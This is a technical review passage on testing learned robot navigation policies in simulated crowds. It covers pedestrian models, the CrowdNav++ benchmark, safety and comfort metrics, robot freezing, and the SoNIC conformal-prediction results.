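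Suppose a robot and a person walk straight towards each other and need to be 0.6 metres apart sideways to pass. If both follow ORCA, each moves 0.3 metres. If the robot doesn't swerve, then in a simplified version of the rule the person moves 0.3 metres, then half of the remaining 0.3 metres, and so on. After four moves, the person has covered 94 percent of the 0.6 metres. A robot that learns by trial and error will learn to drive straight ahead because everyone else gets out of the way. It will then score well on success rate, collisions and arrival time, even though it forces people to move aside.

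Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, prevented this by making the robot invisible to the people, who avoid each other but not the robot. Pushing then leads to collisions. But real people do make room, and Liu and colleagues list the assumption that people never react to the robot as a limitation.

Essentially the same avoidance rule can look reckless or too timid, depending on whether the simulated people react to the robot. In CrowdNav, Chen and colleagues tested a robot that followed ORCA, so it did half of the avoiding and relied on the people for the rest. When the people ignored it, it collided in 57 percent of runs. When they reacted, it never collided but took 12.3 seconds on average, compared with 10.6 for SARL. Chen and colleagues called it conservative, but they had also given it an extra margin of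 0.1 metres in this second test, which probably explains part of the delay.

In a dense crowd, a robot can find it almost impossible to make progress if the simulated people don't cooperate with it. With 20 people in a room of 12 by 12 metres, each has 7.2 square metres on average. Someone who walks at 1 metre per second could be anywhere within 1.25 metres after 1.25 seconds. Adding a typical person's radius of 0.4 metres and a robot's radius of 0.2 metres gives a circle of almost 11 square metres that the robot would have to avoid to be certain of not touching that person. Even with overlaps, 20 such circles would cover most of the room, so a robot that had to be certain of avoiding contact would freeze. People get through such crowds because they expect others to adjust.

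*Social robot navigation*, a review of learning-based methods by Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), describes one project that trained robots with simulated people who adjusted their speed to the available space, and another whose simulated people ignored the robot's path. A third approach uses copies of the robot's own policy as the crowd, and these learn to avoid each other. Alyassi and colleagues consider this a poor substitute because real people don't all behave alike.

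| People in training | Test with people who yield | Test with people who ignore the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield | Pushing can pass for skill | Collisions reveal reliance on others |
| Ignore the robot | The robot may wait for gaps that people would have opened, and look timid | Pushing fails, but a dense crowd may leave no safe way through |

Neither people who ignore the robot nor people who make way for it are right for every purpose, so it makes sense to run each test with both. If the robot hesitates only among people who ignore it, the cause is probably their lack of cooperation. If it also waits among people who would let it pass, it is more likely to be too cautious. To detect pushing, the tester can simulate the same crowd without the robot and check how much sooner everyone arrives.

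### CrowdNav++ as a worked example

CrowdNav is a small test in which people start on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and walk to the opposite side, so they all meet in the middle. CrowdNav++, the simulator of Liu and colleagues, is larger and less orderly. The robot crosses a square of 12 by 12 metres with up to 20 ORCA pedestrians, who all ignore it. They start at random positions and choose a new goal as soon as they reach the old one, so the crowd never disperses. In the harder version, the pedestrians have different body sizes and top speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, and they sometimes change goals on the way.

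How often the simulated people change goals matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues say "occasionally", but *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026), which uses the same simulator, gives each person a 0.5 probability per second of changing goals. At that rate, a person keeps a goal for about two seconds on average. Few real pedestrians are so erratic, and a robot that keeps a wide distance from people might be sensible in this simulation even if it would look timid in a station. A tester should check this setting in the code and report it.

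An episode ends when the robot arrives, hits someone or reaches the 50-second time limit. The robot's top speed is 1 metre per second and the room's diagonal is 17 metres, so even on the longest straight route it could wait for over half a minute and still succeed. Only extreme hesitation therefore causes a timeout, while milder caution results in later arrival times.

Neither CrowdNav nor CrowdNav++ has a cost limit. Both subtract a fixed penalty for collisions from the reward, so a tester who wants to compare a policy with a constrained optimum has to add a limit, such as a maximum collision rate. In CrowdNav, reaching the goal earns 1, a collision loses 0.25, and waiting until time runs out earns 0. Leaving aside discounting and the small penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of someone, attempting a crossing therefore has a higher expected reward than waiting as long as the chance of a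 collision is below 80 percent. CrowdNav++ is much stricter, with 10 for arriving and −20 for a collision, although each metre of progress also earns 2. Robots trained in the two simulators can thus differ in how much risk they take simply because the collision penalties differ.

Some failures in CrowdNav++ may also be unavoidable. A person can walk at 1.5 metres per second, faster than the robot, and won't swerve to avoid it. Even when Liu and colleagues gave their robot everyone's true positions for the next five steps, it succeeded in only 90 percent of the harder episodes. Better training might raise that figure, but a tester shouldn't assume 100 percent is possible.

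### Density, walls and sensing

A tester should vary the number of people and keep the room the same size. If the robot is slow with only five people present, lack of space probably doesn't explain it. If it slows down only with 25, the tester needs to know whether any robot could have gone faster, and can start by comparing it with the reference robots.

The room in CrowdNav++ is a square without walls, and Li and Garcke found that robots sometimes leave it to get around the crowd. Liu and colleagues' robot left the square in 16.1 percent of its successful runs, and an ORCA robot did so in 31.8 percent. Going around the whole crowd is about as cautious as a moving robot can be, yet the benchmark counts it as a success. When Li and Garcke added walls, counted touching them as a collision and retrained Liu and colleagues' robot, its success rate was 74.5 percent, compared with the 87.0 percent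 that Liu and colleagues had reported without walls. The ORCA robot's rate fell from 69 to 47 percent. Walls also make the task harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the robots had relied on leaving the square, but without walls a success doesn't show that a robot can get through a crowd. In Liu and colleagues' small trial with a real robot, all the failures were collisions with walls.

An open square also leaves out the places where people most need to take turns. Alyassi and colleagues included corridors, doorways and intersections in their benchmark because earlier surveys had often overlooked them. A robot at a doorway can't stay safe by taking a detour, so it has to go first or wait.

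Sensing range determines how much of the crowd the robot can plan for. In the original CrowdNav, the robot receives everyone's exact position and velocity. Liu and colleagues limit it to people within 5 metres, while Li and Garcke give 6 metres for the same simulator. With 20 people spread evenly around the room, a robot in the middle would detect about 11 of them at 5 metres and 16 at 6. A robot with short range may be right to slow down near the edge of its view, so a tester who suspects it is too cautious can repeat the run with unlimited range. If the robot speeds up, limited sight was part of the reason it was slow. This works best with a policy that has trained at both ranges, since a sudden change in what it observes could disrupt its behaviour.

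Van Der Meer and colleagues also added random errors to the positions and velocities that the robot observes, with a standard deviation of up to 30 percent of the true value. Their SARL policies, which had trained without these errors, still had a very high success rate among 15 people, but the robot took longer, accelerated harder and passed closer to people.

### Testing under distribution shift

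To test for distribution shift, the tester has to hold back some conditions from both training and the choice of settings. New starting positions alone aren't enough.

Van Der Meer and colleagues tested policies in three situations left out of training: a stream of people the robot must cross at a right angle, a crowd standing still, and people wandering at random in a circle. SARL policies trained in both the circle and the parallel stream handled these best. Policies trained in only one of them succeeded less often than they had in the original tests.

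Testing policies in the setting they weren't trained in also showed that some were too cautious. Policies trained in the circle had a perfect success rate in the stream. Those trained in the stream, where the crowd is denser, had learned to keep well away from people, and they sometimes ran out of time in the circle. Their stream scores alone wouldn't have shown whether that distance was necessary. In the circle it clearly wasn't, because other policies finished in time.

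Three further shifts are worth including:

- **Faster people.** If people walked at up to 1.5 metres per second in training, the test could raise this to 2. With a sensing range of 5 metres, a robot moving at 1 metre per second then has about 1.7 seconds before it meets someone coming straight at it, instead of 2.
- **Another motion model.** Because ORCA people are the easiest, switching from ORCA to social forces is a harder test than the reverse.
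- **Groups.** Neither ORCA nor the basic social force model has anything that keeps friends together, so a robot may learn that any gap between two people is free to use. The tester can give two or three people the same speed and destination, make them walk side by side, and record whether the robot cuts between them.

The tester should change one condition at a time. If a policy does worse, the new condition may be harder, so the tester should also train a second policy in that condition and compare the two. If both do equally badly, the task probably got harder. If only the original policy does badly, it failed to adapt. More collisions mean it was too bold for the new crowd, while more timeouts and late arrivals without more collisions suggest it was too timid.

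### A specification to copy

The following set-up keeps the dimensions of CrowdNav++ but adds walls and people who react. It follows the advice of Van Der Meer and colleagues to train with headed social forces in several settings and then test with ORCA and social forces. Comparing results with published CrowdNav++ scores also requires a run with the original settings.

| Item | Setting |
| --- | --- |
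| Room | 12 by 12 m with walls; touching a wall counts as a collision. A second room with a doorway |
| Robot | Radius 0.2 m, top speed 1 m/s, new command every 0.25 s |
| People | Radius 0.3 to 0.5 m, top speed 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, new goal on arrival; state how often they change goals on the way |
| Crowd size | 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 |
| Training | Headed social force people who ignore the robot; circle crossing and parallel stream |
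| Main test | ORCA people and social force people, each in two versions: ignoring the robot and reacting to it |
| Sensing | 5 m; repeat with unlimited range and with 30 percent measurement error |
| Time limit | 50 s; report arrival times as well as timeouts |
| Held-out conditions | Top speed of 2 m/s; groups of two or three; a stream at a right angle; a standing crowd |
| Reference robots | One that ignores everybody, one that stops within 20 cm of a person, one that follows ORCA |
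| Repetitions | At least 5 training seeds; 500 unseen episodes per condition, the same ones for every robot |

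## Measuring safety, progress and comfort around people

Safety Gym comes with a cost signal, but CrowdNav and its successor don't, so a tester has to choose measures of harm, progress and comfort. One measure isn't enough, because a robot that hardly moves does well on some and one that forces people aside does well on others.

### Success, collisions and timeouts

In CrowdNav++, every episode ends in arrival, a collision or a timeout, so the success, collision and timeout rates add up to 100 percent. Some simulators let the robot carry on after a collision, so "success" may include robots that bumped into people. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends 19 standard measures and defines success simply as reaching the goal. It lists the number of collisions that ends an episode as a setting testers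 should report.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a policy that reached its goal in over 98 percent of episodes at every crowd density they tested. But with 21 people in a 3 by 3 metre arena, it reached it without touching anyone in only 86.4 percent of episodes. They call this second figure the safe success rate and use it as their main measure.

A collision rate doesn't show how hard the impact was or who caused it. If simulated people ignore the robot, one can walk into it while it is standing still, so the tester should record the speeds of both the robot and the person on contact. A robot may also have a low collision rate because it isn't moving. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a standard planner from ROS, a widely used robot software framework, had few collisions but many timeouts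 because it often failed to find a path and stayed still.

### Two policies, 500 episodes

Suppose that two invented policies face the same 500 episodes and that a collision ends an episode.

| Policy | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 450 (90%) | 40 (8%) | 10 (2%) |
| B | 440 (88%) | 5 (1%) | 55 (11%) |

Policy A ranks first on success, but it hits people eight times as often as policy B. The success rate doesn't show this because collisions and timeouts count equally as failures. If the designer allows collisions in at most 2 percent of episodes, the Safety Gym ranking rule puts B first, however many goals A reaches.

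B's 55 timeouts might still mean that it is too cautious. Since both policies faced the same episodes, the tester can check what A did in each of them:

| | B reached the goal | B collided | B timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reached the goal | 423 | 0 | 27 |
| A collided | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A timed out | 2 | 0 | 8 |

B timed out in 55 episodes. A reached the goal in 27 of these, so a way through existed in those, but it hit someone in another 20. If B had behaved like A in all 55, it would have reached the goal 27 more times, but its collision rate would have risen from 1 to 5 percent. Unless B could have told the 27 successes from the 20 collisions in advance, the 2 percent limit justified much of its waiting.

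The second table also shows that the gap in success could easily be due to chance, since A succeeded in 27 episodes where B failed, and B succeeded in 17 where A failed. The gap in collisions is much less likely to be chance, since A collided in 35 episodes where B didn't, and B never collided in an episode where A didn't.

Average travel time can mislead in the other direction. Testers usually average it over successful episodes, because a failed episode has no arrival time, and this favours a policy that fails the hard episodes. Suppose A and B each averaged 14 seconds in the 423 episodes that both completed, and B averaged the same in the 17 that only it completed. A averaged 35 seconds in the 27 episodes where B timed out. A's average over its own successes is then 15.3 seconds and B's is 14.0, so B looks faster only because the episodes where it timed out are excluded.

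A fairer comparison uses the 423 shared episodes. The tester can also plot the share of all 500 episodes that each robot completed safely within 10, 20 or 30 seconds, counting failures as episodes never completed.

### How much a clean record proves

A robot with no collisions in testing may still have a collision rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

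(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 500 episodes without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. At that rate, a robot making 200 trips a day would hit someone about once a day. After 30 episodes without a collision, a more typical number for a real-robot trial, the rate could be as high as 10 percent. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a collision.

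The uncertainty is also large when there are a few collisions. B's 5 in 500 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3 and 2.3 percent, so the test doesn't quite establish that B meets the 2 percent limit. A's rate is between about 6 and 11 percent, clearly over the limit.

These figures apply to a single policy. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 episodes per method at each density but split them over five seeds, so each policy had only 100. A policy with no collisions in 100 episodes could still have a collision rate of up to about 3 percent.

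### Detours and delays

Path length shows detours. The usual score, success weighted by path length (SPL), gives a failed episode 0 and a successful one

shortest possible path / path the robot took,

then averages over all episodes. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the robot goes around the crowd in 14, it scores 0.71. If it waits 20 seconds for the crowd to clear and then drives straight to the goal, it scores a perfect 1. Travel time has the opposite weakness: it shows that the robot was late but not whether it waited, crawled or went the long way round. A tester who suspects excess caution needs both.

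Neither measure includes the time that other people lose. Francis and colleagues therefore list the total time that a chosen group of people and robots take to reach their goals. If a robot saves two seconds by making three people wait a second each, its own travel time falls but the group's total rises by one second.

### Distance and time to collision

The minimum distance is how close the robot came to anyone during an episode. Testers have to say whether they measure it between centres or between surfaces. If the robot has a radius of 0.2 metres and the person 0.4 metres, a distance of 0.7 metres between centres leaves a gap of 0.1 metres. The measure depends on a single moment, so a brief close pass and a full minute at the same distance get the same value. It tends to shrink as the crowd grows, even if the robot drives the same way.

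Distance ignores speed, which time to collision takes into account. Let x be a person's position relative to the robot, v their relative velocity and R the sum of their radii. The time to collision is the smallest t ≥ 0 for which

‖x + v·t‖ = R.

Time to collision is the time until the robot and a person would touch if both kept going straight at their current speeds. If no such time exists, they aren't on a collision course. For example, suppose their centres are 3 metres apart, each is moving straight towards the other at 1 metre per second, and they touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart. Their time to collision is (3 − 0.6) / 2 = 1.2 seconds. The score for an episode is the lowest value reached during it.

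Time to collision doesn't detect a robot moving right beside someone at the same speed, because their paths never meet. It can also give a bad score to an ordinary encounter in a corridor, where two people often walk towards each other until one steps aside. The minimum distance detects the first problem, and examining the robot's path helps with the second.

### Personal space and future paths

The usual thresholds for comfort come from proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from each other. Francis and colleagues illustrate an intimate zone that ends at 0.45 metres and a personal zone that ends at 1.2 metres. They also list a measure called space compliance, defined as the share of the trajectory where the nearest person is closer than a threshold, often 0.5 metres. Despite the name, a higher value under this definition means more intrusion, so testers should state whether higher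 is better in their own version.

The right distance threshold depends on the place. People in a lift cannot keep 1.2 metres apart, and Francis and colleagues point out that the acceptable distance shrinks as a space gets more crowded. If a tester applies the threshold for an open hall to a narrow corridor, a robot can comply only by staying out, so the test rewards robots for avoiding the corridor when it should detect that as a problem.

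Because the measure is a share of time, a robot can also improve it by waiting. A robot that spends 2 seconds of a 10-second crossing too close to someone has an intrusion share of 20 percent. If it waits at a distance for 30 seconds and then makes the same crossing, the share falls to 5 percent. Reporting the seconds of intrusion as well solves this problem.

A robot can stay well outside everyone's personal space and still stand where someone is about to walk. To measure this, the tester counts the time steps at which the robot overlaps a position that a person will occupy within, say, the next 1.25 seconds. In simulation, each person's later recorded positions can serve as the future path. The count includes some harmless intrusions, where the robot moves away before the person arrives. It also misses some intrusions, because when a simulated person swerves around the robot, the recorded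 path no longer leads through it. If the simulated people react to the robot, the tester should compare the robot's position with the path that each person takes in a rerun without the robot.

### Scoring perceived safety with imperfect tracking

All of these measures require people's positions, which are easy to get in simulation and much harder to get with a robot's own sensors. *Quantitative Metrics for Benchmarking Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (Karwowski and Szynkiewicz, 2023) introduced the Social Robot Planner Benchmark, which works in both settings. The benchmark records the run first and calculates the scores afterwards. *Trajectory planning for a social robot using a hybrid trajectory candidates generation* (Karwowski, 2024) gives the formulas.

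Instead of a fixed boundary, the benchmark surrounds each person with a bell-shaped zone that is highest at the person and falls off with distance. At each time step:

1. It shapes the zone to extend furthest in front of the person and least behind.
2. It widens the zone by the uncertainty in the person's tracked position.
3. It reads off the height of the zone at the robot's position, as a percentage of the height at the person's own position.
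4. It keeps the highest percentage among all the people detected.

The final score is the average over the time during which the robot detected at least one person. In symbols, the percentage in the third step is

100 · exp(−½ xᵀ (S + T)⁻¹ x),

where x is the robot's position relative to the person, S is the spread of the personal space and T is the spread of the tracking error. Karwowski illustrates S with variances of 3.0 in front, 1.33 to the side and 0.75 behind. With perfect tracking, a robot 1 metre away then scores 85 percent in front of the person, 69 percent beside them and 51 percent behind them.

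Karwowski includes T so that the robot doesn't receive excessive penalties when, for example, someone disappears behind an obstacle. But the percentage goes up if the peak in the third step comes from the same widened bell, as his description suggests, because widening a bell lowers its peak. With a tracking variance of 0.25, the robot 1 metre behind the person scores 61 percent instead of 51. A robot with worse sensors would then look more intrusive on an identical path. A robot can also look less intrusive than it is, because a person it never detects adds nothing to the score. Anyone comparing robots with different sensors should therefore also calculate the scores from an independent record of where people were.

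The benchmark treats groups in a similar way. People who stand talking to each other leave a shared space in the middle, and the benchmark fits an ellipse to their positions and places a second bell-shaped curve over it. A robot that drives through the centre scores 100 percent, and one at the end of either axis of the ellipse scores about 14 percent. This accounts for groups of friends, which simple distance measures treat as separate obstacles with a gap to drive through. A further score penalises heading straight at someone.

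### The eight principles and the choice of measures

Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adapting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. They divide this into eight principles. The last column of the table gives the closest calculated measure to each principle, which is sometimes a poor substitute.

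| Principle | What the robot should do | Nearest measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Avoid harming people, other robots and the surroundings | Collisions, time to collision |
| Comfort | Avoid annoying or stressing people | Distance, personal-space intrusion, jerky motion |
| Legibility | Move so that others can tell where it is going | None in the standard list |
| Politeness | Be considerate, for example by not cutting people off | Future-path intrusion, in part |
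| Social competency | Follow local norms, such as which side to pass on | None in the standard list |
| Understanding others | Predict what others will do and accommodate it | Time that others need to reach their goals |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or settle a conflict | Timeouts, time spent stationary |
| Context | Weigh the other seven to suit the situation | The thresholds that the tester chooses |

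The principles can conflict. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where arriving matters more than politeness. They explain proactivity with cars at a four-way crossing, where everyone loses time if every driver waits for the others. A robot that always gives way may therefore be safe and comfortable to be around but still slow traffic.

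Francis and colleagues advise testers to report as many of the standard measures as they can, state every threshold, and show the distribution of results as well as the averages. They recommend using calculated measures to weed out bad policies in simulation, then questionnaires to assess the robot's social behavior once it is reliable. They found no convincing way to show that one measure is better than another.

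In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared eleven calculated measures with the ratings that 70 people gave to 24 recorded robot runs. The average distance to the nearest person, time in the intimate zone and time to the goal were among the measures most closely related to the ratings. Path length and social work (a score based on the social force model) were of little use. When the researchers sorted the runs into two groups using all eleven measures, the groups matched those based on people's ratings no better than chance (−0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The best subset of measures reached 0.54, but they picked it from 2,047 combinations using only 24 runs, so it might do much worse on new runs.

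Another option is to train a model to predict the ratings. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, did this with 4,402 rated trajectories, most of them simulated. Their model, SN26, gives one score for both social behaviour and task performance. Such a score can rank policies, but a tester still needs the separate measures to find out why a robot scored badly.

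### Why robots freeze

Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. Once the surroundings get too complex, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, according to the definition quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024).

This happens because the robot's predictions of where people will be become less certain the further ahead they extend, so the area it has to avoid grows. Suppose a person is walking down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide towards a robot with a radius of 0.2 metres. The robot's centre can use 2.6 metres of the width, but it has to stay 0.6 metres from the person's centre, plus a margin of two standard deviations for uncertainty. Suppose also that the standard deviation grows by 0.25 metres for every second of prediction.

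| Seconds ahead | Width the robot must avoid | Width left on each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 m | 0.7 m |
| 1 | 2.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 2 | 3.2 m | None |

The person takes up less than half of the usable width, but the predicted area where they could be in two seconds covers all of it. A robot that moves only when it has a safe path for the next two seconds therefore stops. With more people, the predicted areas merge and block wider spaces.

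More accurate predictions help only up to a point. Sun and colleagues describe a robot and a pedestrian who approach a door from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both, but the robot dodges because it predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle. The pedestrian would probably have moved over a little, but the robot assumed that its own actions would not affect the pedestrian's path. *Frozone* (2020) likewise notes that freezing is hard to avoid completely in dense crowds unless people cooperate.

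Learned policies can also freeze, even though they often have no explicit list of safe paths that could run out. Zhang and colleagues warn that a large collision penalty can teach a policy to stand still. Such a penalty resembles a Lagrangian multiplier that is too high, and the remedy may be to change the training reward rather than the predictions.

Freezing does not always mean a complete stop. Sun and colleagues cite one experiment in which robots stopped completely only at 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which performance had already dropped by a factor of three between 0.2 and 0.55. Twenty people in the 12 by 12 metre room of CrowdNav++ is only 0.14 per square metre, although they can bunch up. If a robot keeps stopping there, crowding alone probably does not explain it.

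### Telling freezing from courteous waiting

The simplest measure of freezing is the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues used it and found that ORCA robots froze more as the crowd grew denser. But it also counts the time a robot spends letting someone through a door, and it can miss a robot that swings back and forth between two directions at normal speed. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) counts this swinging as freezing. Francis and colleagues list a measure that detects it, failure to progress, which counts the times when the robot gets no closer to its goal for a set period.

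To separate freezing from waiting, a tester can log every stop longer than about a second and look at three things.

Where a robot stops often helps distinguish considerate waiting from freezing. A considerate robot waits beside a doorway or just short of someone's path, where others can get by. A frozen one may stand in the doorway or in the middle of a stream of people, so that its caution creates an obstruction. Future-path intrusion during the stop measures this obstruction directly.

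The length of a stop should match its cause. If someone crosses 2 metres in front of the robot at 1 metre per second, a robot that stopped for them should move off after a few seconds, once the way is clear. *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that slows down while pedestrians cross and then speeds up. A robot that is still standing there ten seconds later, or that starts and stops again with nobody near, was probably not stopping to give way.

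The best evidence on whether a stop was necessary is whether the robot had a free path. As when checking a safety filter, the tester can save the simulation's state, this time at the start of the stop, and run several other policies from it, each many times with small random changes in how people move. If they nearly always get through without a collision or an intrusion, the stop was unnecessary. If they get through only about half the time, as A did in the episodes where B timed out, the robot was right to wait. A single successful rerun is weak evidence, because the gap may have looked likely to close even though it stayed open.

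## How conservative learned policies are in simulated crowds

The safest learned policies in simulated crowds rarely freeze and nearly always reach the goal, but they take longer routes. Their caution therefore increases travel time but causes few timeouts. To show that such a policy is too cautious, a tester needs another policy that arrives sooner without more collisions or intrusions. If the faster policy also hits more people, the two policies only trade speed against safety differently.

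The most informative comparisons come from *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trained a robot under a cost limit in the CrowdNav++ setting, among 20 people who ignore it. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to more baselines and another kind of crowd. The main method has the same scores in both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

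### An error band that follows recent misses

A robot that plans around people's predicted paths needs a margin for error. A fixed margin would be too narrow around someone who keeps changing direction and needlessly wide around someone standing still. Conformal prediction sets the margin from past prediction errors, so that it contains the true position a chosen share of the time. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The standard version calibrates the margin once, on stored data, and can fail if people later behave differently. Adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting it while the robot runs.

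SoNIC keeps a separate error band for each person and each of five prediction steps. Write b for the current width of the band in metres. When the person's true position becomes known, the robot compares it with the earlier prediction and updates the band:

b ← b + γ(miss − α),

where miss is 1 if the error was larger than b and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the designer accepts, and γ is a step size. Yao and colleagues set α to 0.1.

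Suppose the band is 0.20 metres, γ is 0.1, and the person is 0.26 metres from the predicted position. The prediction misses, so the band grows to 0.20 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.29 metres. If the next prediction is a hit, the band shrinks to 0.29 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.28 metres. Nine hits undo one miss, so the band settles where about one prediction in ten misses. Every miss widens the band by the same amount, whether the person is 0.06 or 0.60 metres outside it.

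A small step size makes the band slow to react to a sudden turn, and a large one keeps it jumping around. SoNIC therefore runs three estimates side by side, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. It picks one at random each time, favouring those that have recently tracked the errors best. Yao and colleagues found that the bands contained 90.2 to 92.3 percent of true positions, depending on how far ahead the prediction was, against a target of 90 percent.

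### How the band changes the robot's behaviour

SoNIC uses the bands in two ways. First, it adds them to the observation, so the policy receives each person's current position, five predicted positions and the band around each prediction. The policy can then learn to rely on some predictions less than others.

The bands also determine the cost. Each person has a circle around their current position, with a radius equal to the robot's radius plus the person's plus 0.25 metres. Each person also has circles around their first two predicted positions, with the error band replacing the 0.25 metres. The cost at each time step is 2.5 times the deepest intrusion of the robot's centre into any circle. A Lagrangian method holds the average episode cost at about 0.4.

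With a robot radius of 0.2 metres, a person's radius of 0.4 metres and a band of 0.20 metres, the circle around a predicted position has a radius of 0.80 metres. A robot 0.80 metres away incurs no cost. After the miss in the example, the radius grows to 0.89 metres, so a robot at the same distance is 0.09 metres inside the circle and incurs a cost of 0.225, more than half the average cost allowed per episode.

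A limit of 0.4 corresponds to 0.16 metres of intrusion, summed over the whole episode. A robot could reach it in four time steps at a depth of 4 centimetres without touching anyone. But the limit guarantees very little about collisions, because contact means an intrusion of at least 0.25 metres, so an average of 0.16 metres per episode only rules out collision rates above 64 percent. SoNIC's collision rate was much lower in experiments, but this doesn't follow from the limit.

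### What fewer collisions cost in time

The table shows results among people who behave as they did in training. Each policy was tested in 1,250 episodes, and scores for learned methods other than CrowdNav++ are averaged over three training runs. Time covers only successful episodes, and intrusion is the share of time steps in which the robot overlapped a position that someone was about to occupy.

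| Policy | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Time | Intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORCA | 67.8% | 27.5% | 4.6% | 22.8 s | 1.1% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.8% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 14.1 s | 7.7% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 13.1 s | 14.1% |
| Retuned policy without error bands | 92.7% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 12.9 s | 10.6% |
| Error bands in the observation | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 13.4 s | 8.8% |
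| The same plus a fixed penalty for intrusion | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 13.5 s | 6.7% |
| Error bands and a limit on collisions | 93.8% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 19.9 s | 4.7% |
| SoNIC: error bands and a limit on intrusion | 96.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 17.5 s | 2.7% |

(CrowdNav++ here means the policy of Liu and colleagues, and SafeCrowdNav is another earlier learned policy.)

Yao and colleagues claim over 3.72 times fewer collisions than earlier learned policies, based on collision rates of 10.9 percent for SafeCrowdNav and 2.9 percent for SoNIC. Their "8.80% higher" success rate is a relative increase, equal to 7.8 percentage points. But the retuned policy without error bands already had far fewer collisions than CrowdNav++. Its main changes were a simpler reward and a constant amount of random variation in its actions. Compared with that policy, SoNIC had 2.5 times fewer collisions and took 36 percent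 longer.

Most of the extra time came with the limit. Adding the bands to the observation and then a fixed penalty for intrusion lowered the collision rate from 7.3 to 5.1 percent and increased the time by only 0.6 seconds. The effect of each step is small compared with the variation between training runs, so either could be partly due to chance. Replacing the penalty with the limit lowered the rate to 2.9 percent but added another 4.1 seconds.

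The policy with a limit on collisions was too cautious. It took 6.5 seconds longer than the one with the fixed penalty without colliding less often, and it exceeded its own limit of 3 percent. Yao and colleagues explain that a collision produces a cost only at the end of an episode, so the policy gets little information about which earlier action caused it. SoNIC applies a cost whenever the robot comes too close to a person, and its policy was faster, had half as many collisions and intruded less. The more informative cost signal made the policy both less conservative and safer.

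ORCA had the lowest intrusion rate in the table but by far the highest collision rate, so a low intrusion rate doesn't mean a method is safe. Only the robot that followed the social force model timed out often, in 63 percent of episodes.

### Detours rather than waiting

SoNIC's robot spends its extra time driving further. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) reran the method with slightly different body sizes and speeds and got nearly the same result, 97.3 percent success in 17.5 seconds. In those runs, the robot travelled 17.1 metres on average, at about 0.98 metres per second. Its top speed was 1 metre per second, so it could hardly have stopped at all. CrowdNav++ covered 13.1 metres in 14.0 seconds.

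The path lengths that Yao and colleagues published are hard to use. A path of 24.3 metres in 17.5 seconds implies a speed of almost 1.4 metres per second, but the robot is supposed to be limited to 1. The two groups' travel times agree, so they are the safer basis for comparison.

Yao and colleagues show an episode in which the CrowdNav++ robot heads straight for the goal and ends up surrounded, while SoNIC's robot moves out of the crowd at the start. Moving out early may be sensible, but the robot may also be leaving the unwalled square to get around everybody, as Li and Garcke found with other policies. Yao and colleagues don't report how often SoNIC's robot left the square.

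### Loosening the limit

Yao and colleagues also trained SoNIC with higher cost limits, once for each limit, and tested each policy in 1,250 episodes.

| Cost limit | Collisions | Timeouts | Time | Intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 0.2% | 18.5 s | 2.7% |
| 0.6 | 3.0% | 0.2% | 16.2 s | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 13.6 s | 5.6% |
| 1.0 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.5 s | 6.6% |
| 1.2 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 13.0 s | 7.3% |

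The recommended limit is the lowest at which training still works. But raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.6 saved 2.4 seconds, and collisions rose only from 35 to 38, which could easily be chance. If only collisions matter, the standard limit of 0.4 therefore looks stricter than necessary. A designer who also cares about staying out of people's way might still prefer 0.4, because intrusion was lower. Raising the limit from 0.6 to 0.8 saved about as much time again, but collisions rose from 38 to 68, so in this range the stricter limit did make the policy safer.

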